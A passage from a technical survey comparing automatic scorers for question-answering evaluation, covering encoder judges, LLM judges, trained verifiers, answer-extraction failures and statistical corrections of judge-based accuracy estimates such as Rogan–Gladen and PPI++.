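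PEDANTS was tested more broadly, against the judgments of hired annotators who applied the seven rules to 42,090 answers that did not exactly match a reference. It agreed with people more often than the RoBERTa scorer on datasets with short answers, and less often where the answers were longer and depended on meaning. Much of this is due to its vocabulary. It cannot use words missing from its training data, so it often rejects "reduce display luminosity" as a version of "dim the screen brightness". For questions like those in SQuAD or NQ-Open, it is a reasonable choice when speed matters. Its training examples also address BEM's main fault, the shortage of near-miss wrong answers in SQuAD.

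### The errors that remain

Four kinds of error come up repeatedly, whichever scorer is used.

| Kind | Question | Reference | Candidate | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and units | How tall can a giraffe grow? | 16–20 feet | 18 feet | no |
| Partial lists | What is an example of a government monopoly in the United States? | a list without the Postal Service | the United States Postal Service | yes |
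| Added detail | Protective coloring is common in what insect family? | beetle | beetle and Formicidae | no |
| Dates that depend on when one asks | On what date did the Patriots last play the Miami Dolphins? | November 24, 2024 | January 1, 2023 | no |

**Numbers and units.** The verdict on a numerical answer depends on the values and on how much precision the question needs, and similar wording helps little in judging either. The rules in *PEDANTS* require the full range for the giraffe. Kamalloo and colleagues were more lenient and treated "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" as the same answer. PEDANTS agrees with people on about 90% of answers that use another name for the same thing but only 75% of those that depend on numbers. In a check of 30 numerical errors, more than 80% were only differences of format, such as "02/2018" for "Feb, 2018". Converting dates and units to a standard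 form before scoring should remove many of these errors with little effort.

In the NQ-Open study, BEM rejected about two-thirds of the right answers to list questions, and the language-model judges rejected around half. Comparing the two texts more accurately can't solve this when the reference list is incomplete, because a right answer missing from the list, such as the Postal Service, is not equivalent to anything on it. The scorer needs a fuller list or knowledge beyond it.

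Detail added to a correct answer can be harmless, as in "Bergen county, New Jersey" for "Bergen", or it can make the answer wrong, as in the Formicidae example, where the question asks for one family and Formicidae are ants. A scorer that only checks whether the candidate contains the reference will accept both answers. Plausible false details are harder to catch because neither the question nor the reference can be used to detect them.

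Whether a date is correct can depend on when the question was asked. In Badshah and Sajjad's study, a language-model judge accepted January 1, 2023 as an answer about the Patriots, although the reference gave a date in 2024. The earlier date had once been correct, and the judge accepted it with the explanation that it matched the information provided. This was clearly an error, but some cases can't be decided without more information. Bulian and colleagues point out that "4 months ago" and "February 2022" are equivalent answers about the last Olympics only in June 2022. They suggest recording when and where a question was asked and giving the scorer that information.

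Some disputes can be settled only with a fact that isn't in the question, the reference answer or the answer being scored. One *Jeopardy!* question asked for the third-largest planet in the solar system, with Neptune as the reference answer. The judges first rejected "Uranus" but later accepted it, because Neptune has more mass but Uranus has the larger diameter. All seven scorers in the *PEDANTS* study got this one wrong.

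### Figures that cannot be compared

The GPT-3.5 judge was right on 93.6% of FiD's answers to Natural Questions in EVOUNA, and BEM was right on 87% of its NQ-Open sample. These figures aren't directly comparable, because BEM's sample left out exact matches, which are the easy cases, and EVOUNA includes them. About 59% of FiD's answers match a reference exactly. If the judge made no mistakes on those, all its errors fall on the other 41%, where its accuracy is only about 84%. This doesn't show that BEM is more accurate, since the answers came from different systems and different people marked them.

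The choice of answers can change a scorer's agreement with people just as much. BEM agrees with people on 90.7% of the XLNet answers that don't exactly match a reference. Nearly 89% of XLNet's answers on SQuAD do match exactly, so BEM's agreement over all of them would be about 99%. CFMatch's agreement on *Jeopardy!* answers is low, at 36.4%, because that set has only the hardest cases.

Measures with the same name can also differ. Kamalloo and colleagues used strict exact match, which counted 12.6% of InstructGPT's answers as correct. Wang and colleagues tested the same model, under the name GPT-3.5, but accepted any answer that contained a reference answer, which gave 50.7%. Studies also used different thresholds for BERTScore and BLEURT. The "BERT" in the *Jeopardy!* table and the RoBERTa scorer in *PEDANTS* follow BEM's design, but Li and colleagues trained both themselves, so the results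 for these two scorers are not results for BEM.

People also follow different rules when marking answers. Kamalloo and colleagues accept both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as answers to when the fiftieth star was added to the American flag. Under the rules in *PEDANTS*, a year alone is wrong if the reference gives a full date. A scorer trained on either set of marks would match the other less often, even though its ability to interpret answers had not declined.

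Comparisons between scorers are safest within one study, where all of them grade the same answers and are checked against the same human judgments. Even these comparisons can be uneven. On WikiQA and TREC-QA, Gabburo and colleagues gave SQuArE five references per question and BEM one, so SQuArE's lead on those datasets comes partly from the extra references.

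## Small encoder scorers compared with generative judges and trained verifiers

A generative judge needs only a prompt, with no training on correctness labels. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave the judges they tested nearly the same instructions as Nemotron, the model that labelled their data, with marker lines to show where each of the three texts starts and ends. A short program then reads the verdict from the judge's last line. Used this way, the judge gives no score, so a developer has to change the instructions, rather than tune a threshold, to make it stricter or more lenient.

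A generative judge can be prompted to give only a verdict or to reason first. Reasoning costs more because the model generates more text, and the benefit is uncertain. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that it did not improve accuracy in Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models of many sizes. In *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o gained half a point from reasoning on one test set and lost a quarter of a point on another, while the cost of grading 6,122 answers rose from $13.09 to $20.15. But a small model may judge poorly when it can give only a verdict. When *Revisiting NLI* restricted Llama-3.1-8B to a single output of 0 or 1, its verdicts were almost unrelated to people's.

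The wording of the prompt also affects a judge's accuracy. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B grade the same answers with two prompts, and its accuracy was 78.5% with one and about 63% with the other. Studies that use the same judge with different prompts are therefore using different measures.

### Verifiers trained for the task

A trained verifier is a generative model fine-tuned to give these verdicts. It can still read long answers and formulas, but it needs less careful instructions and can be much smaller.

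xVerify's developers collected 191,600 answers from 19 language models to questions from 24 datasets. The questions are multiple choice, mathematics, short answer or classification. The training set is a sample of 36,941 answers, which GPT-4o labelled twice with different prompts. People then checked the harder mathematics problems and every case where the two labels differed. People labelled every answer in the test set (5,194 answers) and in a "generalization" set (5,366 answers to questions from seven other datasets).

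The developers then enlarged all three sets by changing option letters to numerals, replacing mathematical answers with equivalent expressions, and rewording the final statement in more than a thousand ways. They fine-tuned 14 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the resulting data.

| Judge | Test set | Generalization set | Mathematics in the generalization set |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 96.9% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
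| xVerify, 7 billion | 97.5% | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| xVerify, 32 billion | 97.4% | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 96.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 97.0% | 95.9% | 94.7% |

Size makes little difference except in mathematics. The verifiers do about as well as GPT-4o, unsurprisingly, since it supplied most of their training labels. General training as a judge was less effective than training on this task. JudgeLM-33B, trained to rate answer quality, was right on only 52% of the test set. None of the rule-based grading tools reached 80%.

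Most of these answers are easy to grade, so verifiers differ little on them. Liu and colleagues built a harder benchmark, VerifierBench, from more than 1.3 million answers by over 50 models. Three Qwen2.5 models graded every answer, and the researchers discarded the answers on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, then graded the rest with several prompts. Answers that got the same verdict from each prompt went into the training pool. People labelled the remaining answers, and most of the valuable cases became the test set.

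Annotators could also label an answer "invalid", for example because it stops halfway, repeats itself endlessly or responds to a faulty question. Invalid answers make up about 7% of the test set and count as incorrect in the main results. VerifierBench excludes proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers whose acceptable margin of error was unclear, so it is hard but does not cover the most debatable cases.

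CompassVerifier is a trained verifier that comes in three sizes. Its training data includes formulas that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote in equivalent forms, with a computer algebra program checking the rewrites. It also includes examples based on more than 20 kinds of error that experts had found in 5,000 labelled answers. These two additions raised the 7B version's accuracy from 84.0% to 87.5%.

On VerifierBench, the 3B, 7B and 32B versions of CompassVerifier reached 85.0%, 87.5% and 90.8%. GPT-4.1 reached 81.1%, and the 8B version of xVerify reached 80.8%, far below its results on its own test sets. The Qwen2.5 models that had filtered the answers scored between 57% and 64%, but most answers stayed in the benchmark because at least one of these models had misjudged them, so these scores don't show how well the models judge ordinary answers. The 32B CompassVerifier was right on 84.1% of mathematical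 answers, against 95.1% of knowledge answers. Answers consisting of a sequence of items were especially hard, and none of the comparison models of similar size reached a classification F1 of 40% on them.

### Writing the rules down

Some disagreements between verifiers come from conventions that nobody has stated. An answer of 1 + 3.14 is wrong for 1 + π in an exact calculation, but acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. A trained verifier may learn such a convention, but a person can't inspect or correct it. *AutoVerifier* (August 2026) turns the conventions into explicit rules instead:

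1. A language model grades 5,000 labelled examples, and the system groups its errors by type.
2. For each recurring type, GPT-5.5 drafts a rule card, which states when the rule applies, how to compare the answers, and when to abstain. The card also lists supporting examples and counterexamples.
3. If the comparison is mechanical, the card becomes a piece of code that returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". If it needs judgement, it becomes extra guidance in the prompt.
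4. The system runs each new piece of code on all 5,000 examples and rejects it if it introduces any new error.

One card covers a missing unit. The question asks for a torque in newton metres, the reference answer is "6.79Nm", and the candidate answer is "6.79". The rule accepts the candidate because the question specifies the unit, but it abstains if the candidate contains several final numbers.

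The rules are fixed after construction. They run first, as code, and GPT-5.4-Mini grades only the answers on which every rule abstains. The table compares this combined system with other verifiers on four benchmarks. VerifyBench is a general benchmark with a harder companion set, and SCI-VerifyBench covers scientific answers.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
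|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (fixed rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% | 60.3% | 59.9% |
| xVerify, 8B | 92.0% | 83.1% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | 92.6% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 90.8% |
| CoSineVerifier, 4B, with calculation tools | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% | – |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, official prompts | 96.3% | 90.3% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| AutoVerifier | 96.8% | 92.4% | 89.9% | 93.1% |

AutoVerifier averages 93.05% across the four benchmarks, against 91.03% for the same language model with the official prompts. The improved prompt alone reached 91.29%, so most of the gain comes from the code. The code decided 32% of the answers, corrected 149 errors and never contradicted a benchmark label. However, AutoVerifier beats the best earlier verifier on each benchmark by only 0.1 to 0.5 points. On the three benchmarks they share, AutoVerifier averages 93.0% and CoSineVerifier 92.7%.

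Scores this high are close to the limit of what the labels can measure. In a manual check of 80 cases where AutoVerifier still disagreed with the benchmark, 53 involved a doubtful label or an ambiguous question, and 27 were the verifier's errors. If those cases are typical, about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements are not verifier errors, and a lead of half a point means little.

### What pattern-based extraction does to scores

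Many evaluations still use fixed rules instead of a judge or verifier. They instruct the model to end its response with "Final answer:" and the answer, extract the text after that phrase with a regular expression, and compare it with the reference using a rule. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this method on 36 models and 15 benchmarks, using exact match for multiple choice, a word-overlap measure for questions about a passage, and Math-Verify for mathematics.

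The method can fail when the model doesn't write the expected line, because there is then nothing to extract. Llama-3 70B left the line out of 92% of its responses on MATH, a set of competition problems, and its measured accuracy was 73 points too low. Llama-3 8B left it out of only 18.5%.

A response can also include the final-answer line but fail to match the reference. On one MATH problem with the reference 45, Falcon-3 7B ended with "Final answer:" and 45 inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it, which did not count as a match. On questions about a passage, the larger Gemma-3 models followed the format almost perfectly but still lost 28 to 31 points, mostly because their final answers contained more words than the reference.

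The number of points lost varies enough between models to change their ranking. On multiple choice, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points and fell by an average of 18 places among the 36 models, while Gemma-3 4B lost nothing and rose by six. The resulting difference in their ranks mostly reflects formatting rather than ability.

Stricter instructions are a poor remedy. When models had to reply with only the final line, their average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 73.6% to 43.1% because they had no room to work out the answer. Calling the encoder only when extraction fails uses less compute than calling it on every answer, but it raised accuracy on questions about a passage only from 73.0% to 75.2%, compared with 89.2% when the encoder scored every answer. The gain was small because most errors on these questions occur after a successful extraction.

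### BERT-as-a-Judge against larger judges

BERT-as-a-Judge is the 210-million-parameter encoder that the same team trained to replace pattern matching. The table compares it with two general language models about 60 times its size, and with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 that the team fine-tuned on the same data and with equal compute. All the generative judges gave a verdict without reasoning. An asterisk marks benchmarks whose training questions were in the encoder's training set.

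| Benchmark | BERT-as-a-Judge | Qwen-3 0.6B, fine-tuned | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiple choice** | | | | |
| ARC-Challenge* | 99.4% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| ARC-Easy* | 99.7% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| MMLU* | 98.5% | 94.3% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| GPQA | 93.5% | 82.0% | 95.3% | 92.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 96.4% | 87.5% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 98.6% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
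| **Questions about a passage** | | | | |
| HotpotQA* | 90.8% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 89.6% |
| SQuAD-v2* | 89.3% | 84.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| CoQA | 88.2% | 89.8% | 80.9% | 90.0% |
| DROP | 88.2% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 92.5% |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| GSM8K* | 98.8% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| MATH* | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 89.8% | 87.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 92.5% | 86.3% | 93.5% | 92.8% |
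| ASDiv | 95.1% | 95.9% | 97.8% | 96.3% |

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the encoder consistently matches or surpasses the larger judges. It is best or joint best on four benchmarks, all of which it trained on. On each of the eight benchmarks it did not train on, at least one other judge does better, though often by less than a point. The encoder averages 95.7% on the seven benchmarks it trained on, compared with 94.4% for Gemma-3 12B, and 92.8% on the other eight, compared with 93.7%. This is still a remarkable result for such a small model.

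Its largest deficit is on DROP, where questions often require counting or arithmetic over a passage. The results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, look better than they are. The models solved only about 20% of the 2024 problems and 14% of the 2025 problems, so a judge that rejected every answer would score about 80% and 86%.

The AIME averages also hide large differences between models. The encoder judged 60% of OLMo-3 32B's answers to the 2024 problems correctly, and 70% of Ministral-3 14B's. These figures are rough, with only 30 problems per model, but the encoder's accuracy on GPQA was also by far the lowest for OLMo-3 32B, at 77.7%. OLMo-3 32B left out the "Final answer" line in half of its GPQA responses, and both models left it out in at least 80% of their responses to the 2024 AIME problems. The encoder was trained on responses in that format and probably depends on it.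 The version trained on free-form answers should depend on it less.

The encoder has less trouble with answers from unfamiliar models than with unfamiliar formatting. When it was retrained without the answers from four model families, its accuracy in grading those families mostly changed by less than a point and fell by three points at most. After training only in English, the encoder also graded answers to translated MMLU questions in 12 languages with at least 95.8% accuracy.

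The encoder takes about 0.2 seconds to score an answer on the processor of an Apple M1 computer, so a million answers would take 56 hours on one machine. At the prices in the xVerify study, scoring them with GPT-4o would cost about $2,100, or $3,300 with reasoning.

### What accuracy against synthetic labels can show

The percentages in the table measure agreement with Nemotron's labels, although the paper refers to alignment with human judgements. The encoder and the small Qwen-3 model were trained on those labels and the two large judges were not, which may explain some of the encoder's advantage.

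The check by human annotators limits how much this can matter. On SQuAD-v2, people agreed with Nemotron on 97.1% of the sampled answers. If that rate holds for all the answers, a judge's accuracy against people can differ from its accuracy against Nemotron by at most 2.9 points. The encoder would then match people on at least 86.4% of SQuAD-v2 answers and the two large judges on at most 84.0%, so the encoder would still lead. On DROP, where the limit is 3.3 points, Gemma-3 could match people on as few as 89.2% of answers and the encoder on as many as 91.5%, so their order is uncertain. The order of the encoder and the two large judges is also uncertain on every multiple-choice benchmark.

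The labels can show that a small encoder reproduces the verdicts of Nemotron, a much larger model, with a fraction of the compute, but not that the encoder is better than Nemotron. Any disagreement with Nemotron counts as an error, even when Nemotron is wrong.

The table also doesn't show whether an encoder is better than a generative model of similar size. The fine-tuned Qwen-3 did worse on most benchmarks, but it is three times as large as the encoder, so with the same computation it would have had less training. xVerify's smallest model shows that half a billion parameters can be enough for a generative verifier, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not test xVerify or CompassVerifier.

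### Scoring by entailment

A developer with no labelled answers can use a model trained for natural language inference. The model reads two texts and predicts whether the first entails the second (makes it true), contradicts it or does neither. *Revisiting NLI* (November 2025) gives a ready-made DeBERTa encoder the question and candidate answer as the first text and the question and reference answer as the second. It scores the candidate by the predicted probability of entailment.

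An improved version adds a flag m, which is 1 if the reference appears word for word in the candidate and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression on answers to 5,000 separate questions sets the weights:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w_1 e + w_2 m + b)$$

The paper prints the formula without the constant b, but the formula needs it. With positive weights and no constant, every answer would score at least 0.5, the threshold for acceptance.

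Entailment suits the task because it is directional. A candidate that omits part of the reference does not entail it, but one that includes the whole reference and adds detail does. The method therefore tests the first condition of answer equivalence, that the candidate omits nothing in the reference, but not the second, that it adds nothing misleading.

The researchers tested it on 3,000 answers that five language models gave to questions from five datasets. Three people judged each answer, and the majority verdict counted. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts. The two error rates are calculated from the accuracy, classification F1 and correlation in the paper.

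| Scorer | Accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment with word-for-word flag | 84.5% | 17% | 12% | 0.66 |
| Entailment alone | 83.6% | 19% | 10% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 18% | 13% | 0.64 |
| BEM | 82.3% | 13% | 32% | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% | 37% | 63% | 0.00 |

The abstract gives 89.9% for the entailment method, which doesn't match the results table. About 73% of the answers were right, so a scorer that accepted every answer would be that accurate. BEM was nearly as accurate as the others but accepted almost a third of the wrong answers, which fits its known weakness for invented details. Llama-3.1-8B accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate.

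The entailment method leads GPT-4o by 27 answers out of 3,000, too few to establish that it is better. GPT-4o also had to answer with a single digit, and newer judges are stronger. On medical exam questions, the best scorers were right only 65% to 74% of the time. Entailment scoring is a good choice for factual questions when there is no budget for labels, but its error rate of about 15% is high for comparing strong systems.

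### How closely recent judges match the truth

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used no human labels in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. Their 755 questions about perovskite solar cells have answers, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices, that a program can compute from a database of 45,441 measured devices. Six systems each answered every question in a few sentences, giving 4,530 answers. Only 20.4% were correct, so a judge that rejected every answer would be 79.6% accurate, which makes kappa more informative than accuracy.

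Three judges graded the answers under three conditions. The first gave them the reference answer and a tolerance for numerical answers. The second gave them what the system had retrieved, including the database queries of the one system that used them, but no reference answer. The third gave them only the question and the candidate answer.

| Judge | Kappa with the reference | Kappa with retrieved material | Kappa with neither |
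|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

With the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the right ones. Without it, the judge accepted 11% of the wrong answers and rejected 31% of the right ones. The retrieved passages hardly helped, because there were at most eight, too few to establish a median over hundreds of papers. Wrong answers based on database queries were the most convincing. With only the question and answer, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of them. Access to the queries and their results reduced this to 26.0%, and the reference reduced it to 0.8%.

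Even with the reference answer, the small judges Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B accepted 17% and 10% of the wrong answers, respectively, although the task was mostly to compare two numbers under a stated rule. Without the reference, Qwen3-14B performed close to chance. It had also generated the answers it was grading, which probably made their mistakes harder for it to detect.

A kappa of 0.98 is close to the best a judge can do, because the reference was exact and the rule explicit. Agreement with people is lower where the judge has to decide what counts as equivalent. Nemotron's 97.5% agreement with people corresponds to a kappa of about 0.95, if the sample had the same share of right answers as the benchmarks. GPT-5.4-Mini's 90.8% on VerifierBench, which has human labels and difficult cases, corresponds to roughly 0.80. Both estimates assume that the judge and the people accept the same share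 of answers. They are in line with the values of 0.73 to 0.90 that Badshah and Sajjad found for language-model judges in 2025.

The gap between a kappa of 0.56 and one of 0.98 is much larger than any gap between good scorers that have a reference. When a reference is missing, creating one will usually improve grading more than choosing a better judge, at least for questions the judge can't answer from its own knowledge.

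### Choosing a scorer

For multiple choice, plain numbers and short factual answers, a small encoder is the best default when there are many answers to grade. On answers like those in its training data, it is nearly as accurate as a judge 60 times its size. If the questions are of a new kind, people should first grade a few hundred answers by hand, and the developer should check the encoder's errors separately for each system, since an average can hide a failure like the one with OLMo-3.

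Formulas, sequences and multi-part answers need a trained verifier such as CompassVerifier, or a strong general model. Explicit code is worth adding for anything it can check with certainty, such as units and option letters. If the acceptable margin of error is known, it should be stated in the prompt or the code, because otherwise each judge will apply its own.

A frontier model is the better choice for scoring a small number of difficult answers, especially long ones that depend on technical knowledge. With so few answers, the cost is unimportant, and no smaller scorer in these studies agreed with the computed answers nearly as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did.

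Some evaluations run for years, and their results are comparable only if the scorer stays the same. An encoder with saved weights and a fixed threshold gives the same score for the same input, apart from rounding differences between machines. A downloaded verifier can be almost as stable if the developer also fixes the prompt and always takes the most probable output. A hosted model can be very consistent in the short term. When Han and colleagues had 300 answers graded again with the reference, 99.7% of the verdicts stayed the same. But the provider can change or withdraw the model, and AutoVerifier has the same weakness because two-thirds of its verdicts come from GPT-5.4-Mini. A practical arrangement is to use a fixed encoder for routine comparisons and have a stronger judge regrade a random sample from time to time, with people resolving any disagreements between the two.

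## From single verdicts to a system's accuracy

The average of a scorer's verdicts is the usual estimate of a system's accuracy, but the scorer's errors bias it.

Let p be the system's true accuracy, a the share of right answers that the scorer accepts (its sensitivity) and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A share p of the answers is right and a share 1 − p is wrong, so on average the measured accuracy M is

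$$M = a\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (a-f)\,p$$

Suppose a scorer accepts 92% of right answers (a = 0.92) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.10), so it agrees with people on about nine answers in ten. A system that is right 30% of the time gets a measured accuracy of 0.92 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 34.6%, and one that is right 80% of the time gets 75.6%. The measured gap between them is 41 points, compared with a true gap of 50. The scorer multiplies every difference in accuracy by a − f, known as Youden's J, which is 0.82 here.

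Weak systems score too high because the scorer accepts some of their many wrong answers. Strong systems score too low because most of the scorer's errors on their answers are false rejections. The two kinds of error cancel when a system's true accuracy p equals f/(f + 1 − a), where a is the share of correct answers the scorer accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. For this scorer, that is 56%. A perfect system would score 92%. If a and f are the same for every system, the scorer still ranks the systems correctly, apart from chance.

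Scoring more answers does not remove the bias. With 10,000 answers, the usual 95% margin of error around 75.6% is less than one point, so the interval excludes the true accuracy of 80%.

### Correcting the average

Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{M - f}{a - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the stronger system, it gives an accuracy of (0.756 − 0.10)/0.82 = 0.80, which is the true value.

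The developer has to know a and f, so people must mark a sample of answers that the scorer has also judged. If the sample contains $n_R$ right and $n_W$ wrong answers, and the scorer alone judges n others, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(a-f)^2}\left[\frac{M(1-M)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_W} + \frac{p^2 a(1-a)}{n_R}\right]$$

The first term shrinks as the scorer grades more answers, which takes little effort, but the other two shrink only as people mark more. Dividing by the square of J makes the correction very unstable when the scorer is poor. At J = 0.2, it multiplies the variance by 25.

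The correction can also give impossible results. With the rates above, it turns a measured accuracy of 95% into 104%. It doesn't help with a measured rate of zero either, because it gives zero or less whatever the scorer's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for transaction agents, concludes that a judge's rate of 0% puts no bound on the true rate without independent human data.

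Human marks on a random sample already give an unbiased estimate of accuracy, so the correction is worthwhile only if its estimate is more precise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the condition under which it is. Suppose the scorer is equally accurate on right and wrong answers and has unlimited answers to judge. It must be at least 85% accurate to help at all. At 90% accuracy, it helps only for systems that are right between 17% and 83% of the time.

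### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the same two sets of answers but estimates the scorer's average error directly. Let h be the share of the marked sample that people accept, and s the share of the same sample that the scorer accepts. The estimate is

$$\hat{p} = M + (h - s)$$

Suppose the scorer accepts 75.6% of 10,000 answers. In a separate sample of 200, people accept 160 and the scorer accepts 151. The scorer's acceptance rate is 4.5 points too low on that sample, so adding 4.5 points to 75.6% gives an estimated system accuracy of 80.1%.

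A refinement called PPI++ gives the scorer a weight λ:

$$\hat{p} = h + \lambda\,(M - s)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human marks. The developer estimates the best weight from the data, so a poor scorer has little influence.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, unless the scorer is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance any standard method can reach. The table applies the variance formulas to the scorer above, with 10,000 scored answers and a random 200 that people also marked. It gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

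| True accuracy | Human marks alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

For the system that is right 95% of the time, the first two corrections are worse than ignoring the scorer, because the scorer makes more errors than the system does. PPI++ still helps a little.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measures the gain in extra human labels. The gain depends on the squared correlation between the scorer's verdicts and people's, which is 0.58 for the 80% system and 0.30 for the 95% system. With PPI++, the 200 human labels are worth about 470 for the 80% system and 280 for the 95% system. Arawjo considers a judge with a squared correlation below 0.2 too poor to use and advises using one only if the value is at least 0.4,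 so the same scorer can be worth using for one system but hardly worth using for a more accurate one.

With weak judges, these methods may be no better than using the human votes alone. Chen and colleagues tested them on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The marked sample was 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 per pair of models. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. By the textbook formula, that many human votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. These judges compared responses without a reference answer, which is a harder task than most scorers face.

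Arawjo warns against skipping the correction even when a judge agrees closely with people. In simulations comparing systems with no true difference, tests on raw five-point judge ratings gave the most false findings when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced false findings but did not eliminate them. A likely reason is that an accurate judge adds little noise, so a small bias towards one system can easily look like a real difference.

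### Which answers people should mark

Prediction-powered inference requires the marked answers to be a random sample of the answers under evaluation. Suppose a developer reuses marks from an older system that was right 30% of the time. The scorer overrates that system by 4.6 points, so the method subtracts 4.6 points from the new system's raw average of 75.6%. The result, 71.0%, is further from the true accuracy of 80% than the raw average was.

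The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 80%, because it uses only a and f, which are the same for both systems in this example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favours it for this reason, despite its larger variance. Reusing one set of human marks for many systems would also save a lot of work.

However, a scorer's error rates often differ between systems. The GPT-3.5 judge in EVOUNA, for example, was much less accurate on Bing Chat's long answers than on FiD's short ones. Suppose system A is right 75% of the time, and the scorer accepts the usual 92% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. System B is right 80% of the time but writes longer answers, and the scorer accepts only 80% of its right answers and the same 10% of its wrong ones. The measured accuracies are 71.5% for A and 66.0% for B, so the better system appears 5.5 points worse. Correcting both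 with A's rates gives 75.0% and 68.3%, which increases the false gap to 6.7 points, because the correction multiplies every difference by 1/J, including those caused only by the scorer's errors.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler found a severe case of this in real data. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, little better than chance.

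| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate marked samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong conclusion look even more certain. Using separate error rates avoided this, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right direction, but its interval missed the true value.

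The results on the mathematics questions were less extreme. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference between the judge's J values for them (0.40 and 0.52) could be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore advises reporting J for each system, along with the difference in J and its uncertainty. Sharing error rates safely requires a small difference in J, but a small difference does not guarantee that sharing them is safe.

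J is often much higher when the judge has a reference. On the computed answers about solar cells, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 had a J of about 0.98, so its raw average would be off by at most 2.3 points. For close comparisons, though, it is still safest to have people mark a random sample from each system and use PPI++. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, which is a bare minimum. The standard methods no longer apply if people choose what to mark next based on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends them to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

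### AVA's estimates for whole systems

Vu and Moschitti relied on the threshold they had fitted to development data rather than correcting AVA's average with a formula. At that threshold the two kinds of error roughly cancel, but the estimate will drift again for systems that are much better or worse than those in the development data.

They used two measures to compare AVA's estimates with people's. The root mean square error describes the typical size of the difference. If $M_i$ is AVA's estimate for system i and $h_i$ is the human figure, the error over k systems is

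$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(M_i-h_i)^2}$$

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. The other measure, Kendall's tau, concerns only the order of the systems. Take every pair of systems and count the pairs that AVA and people put in the same order (c) and in the opposite order (d). Then

$$\tau = \frac{c-d}{c+d}$$

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Vu and Moschitti calculated a version called tau-b, which is also lower when one ranking has ties that the other lacks.

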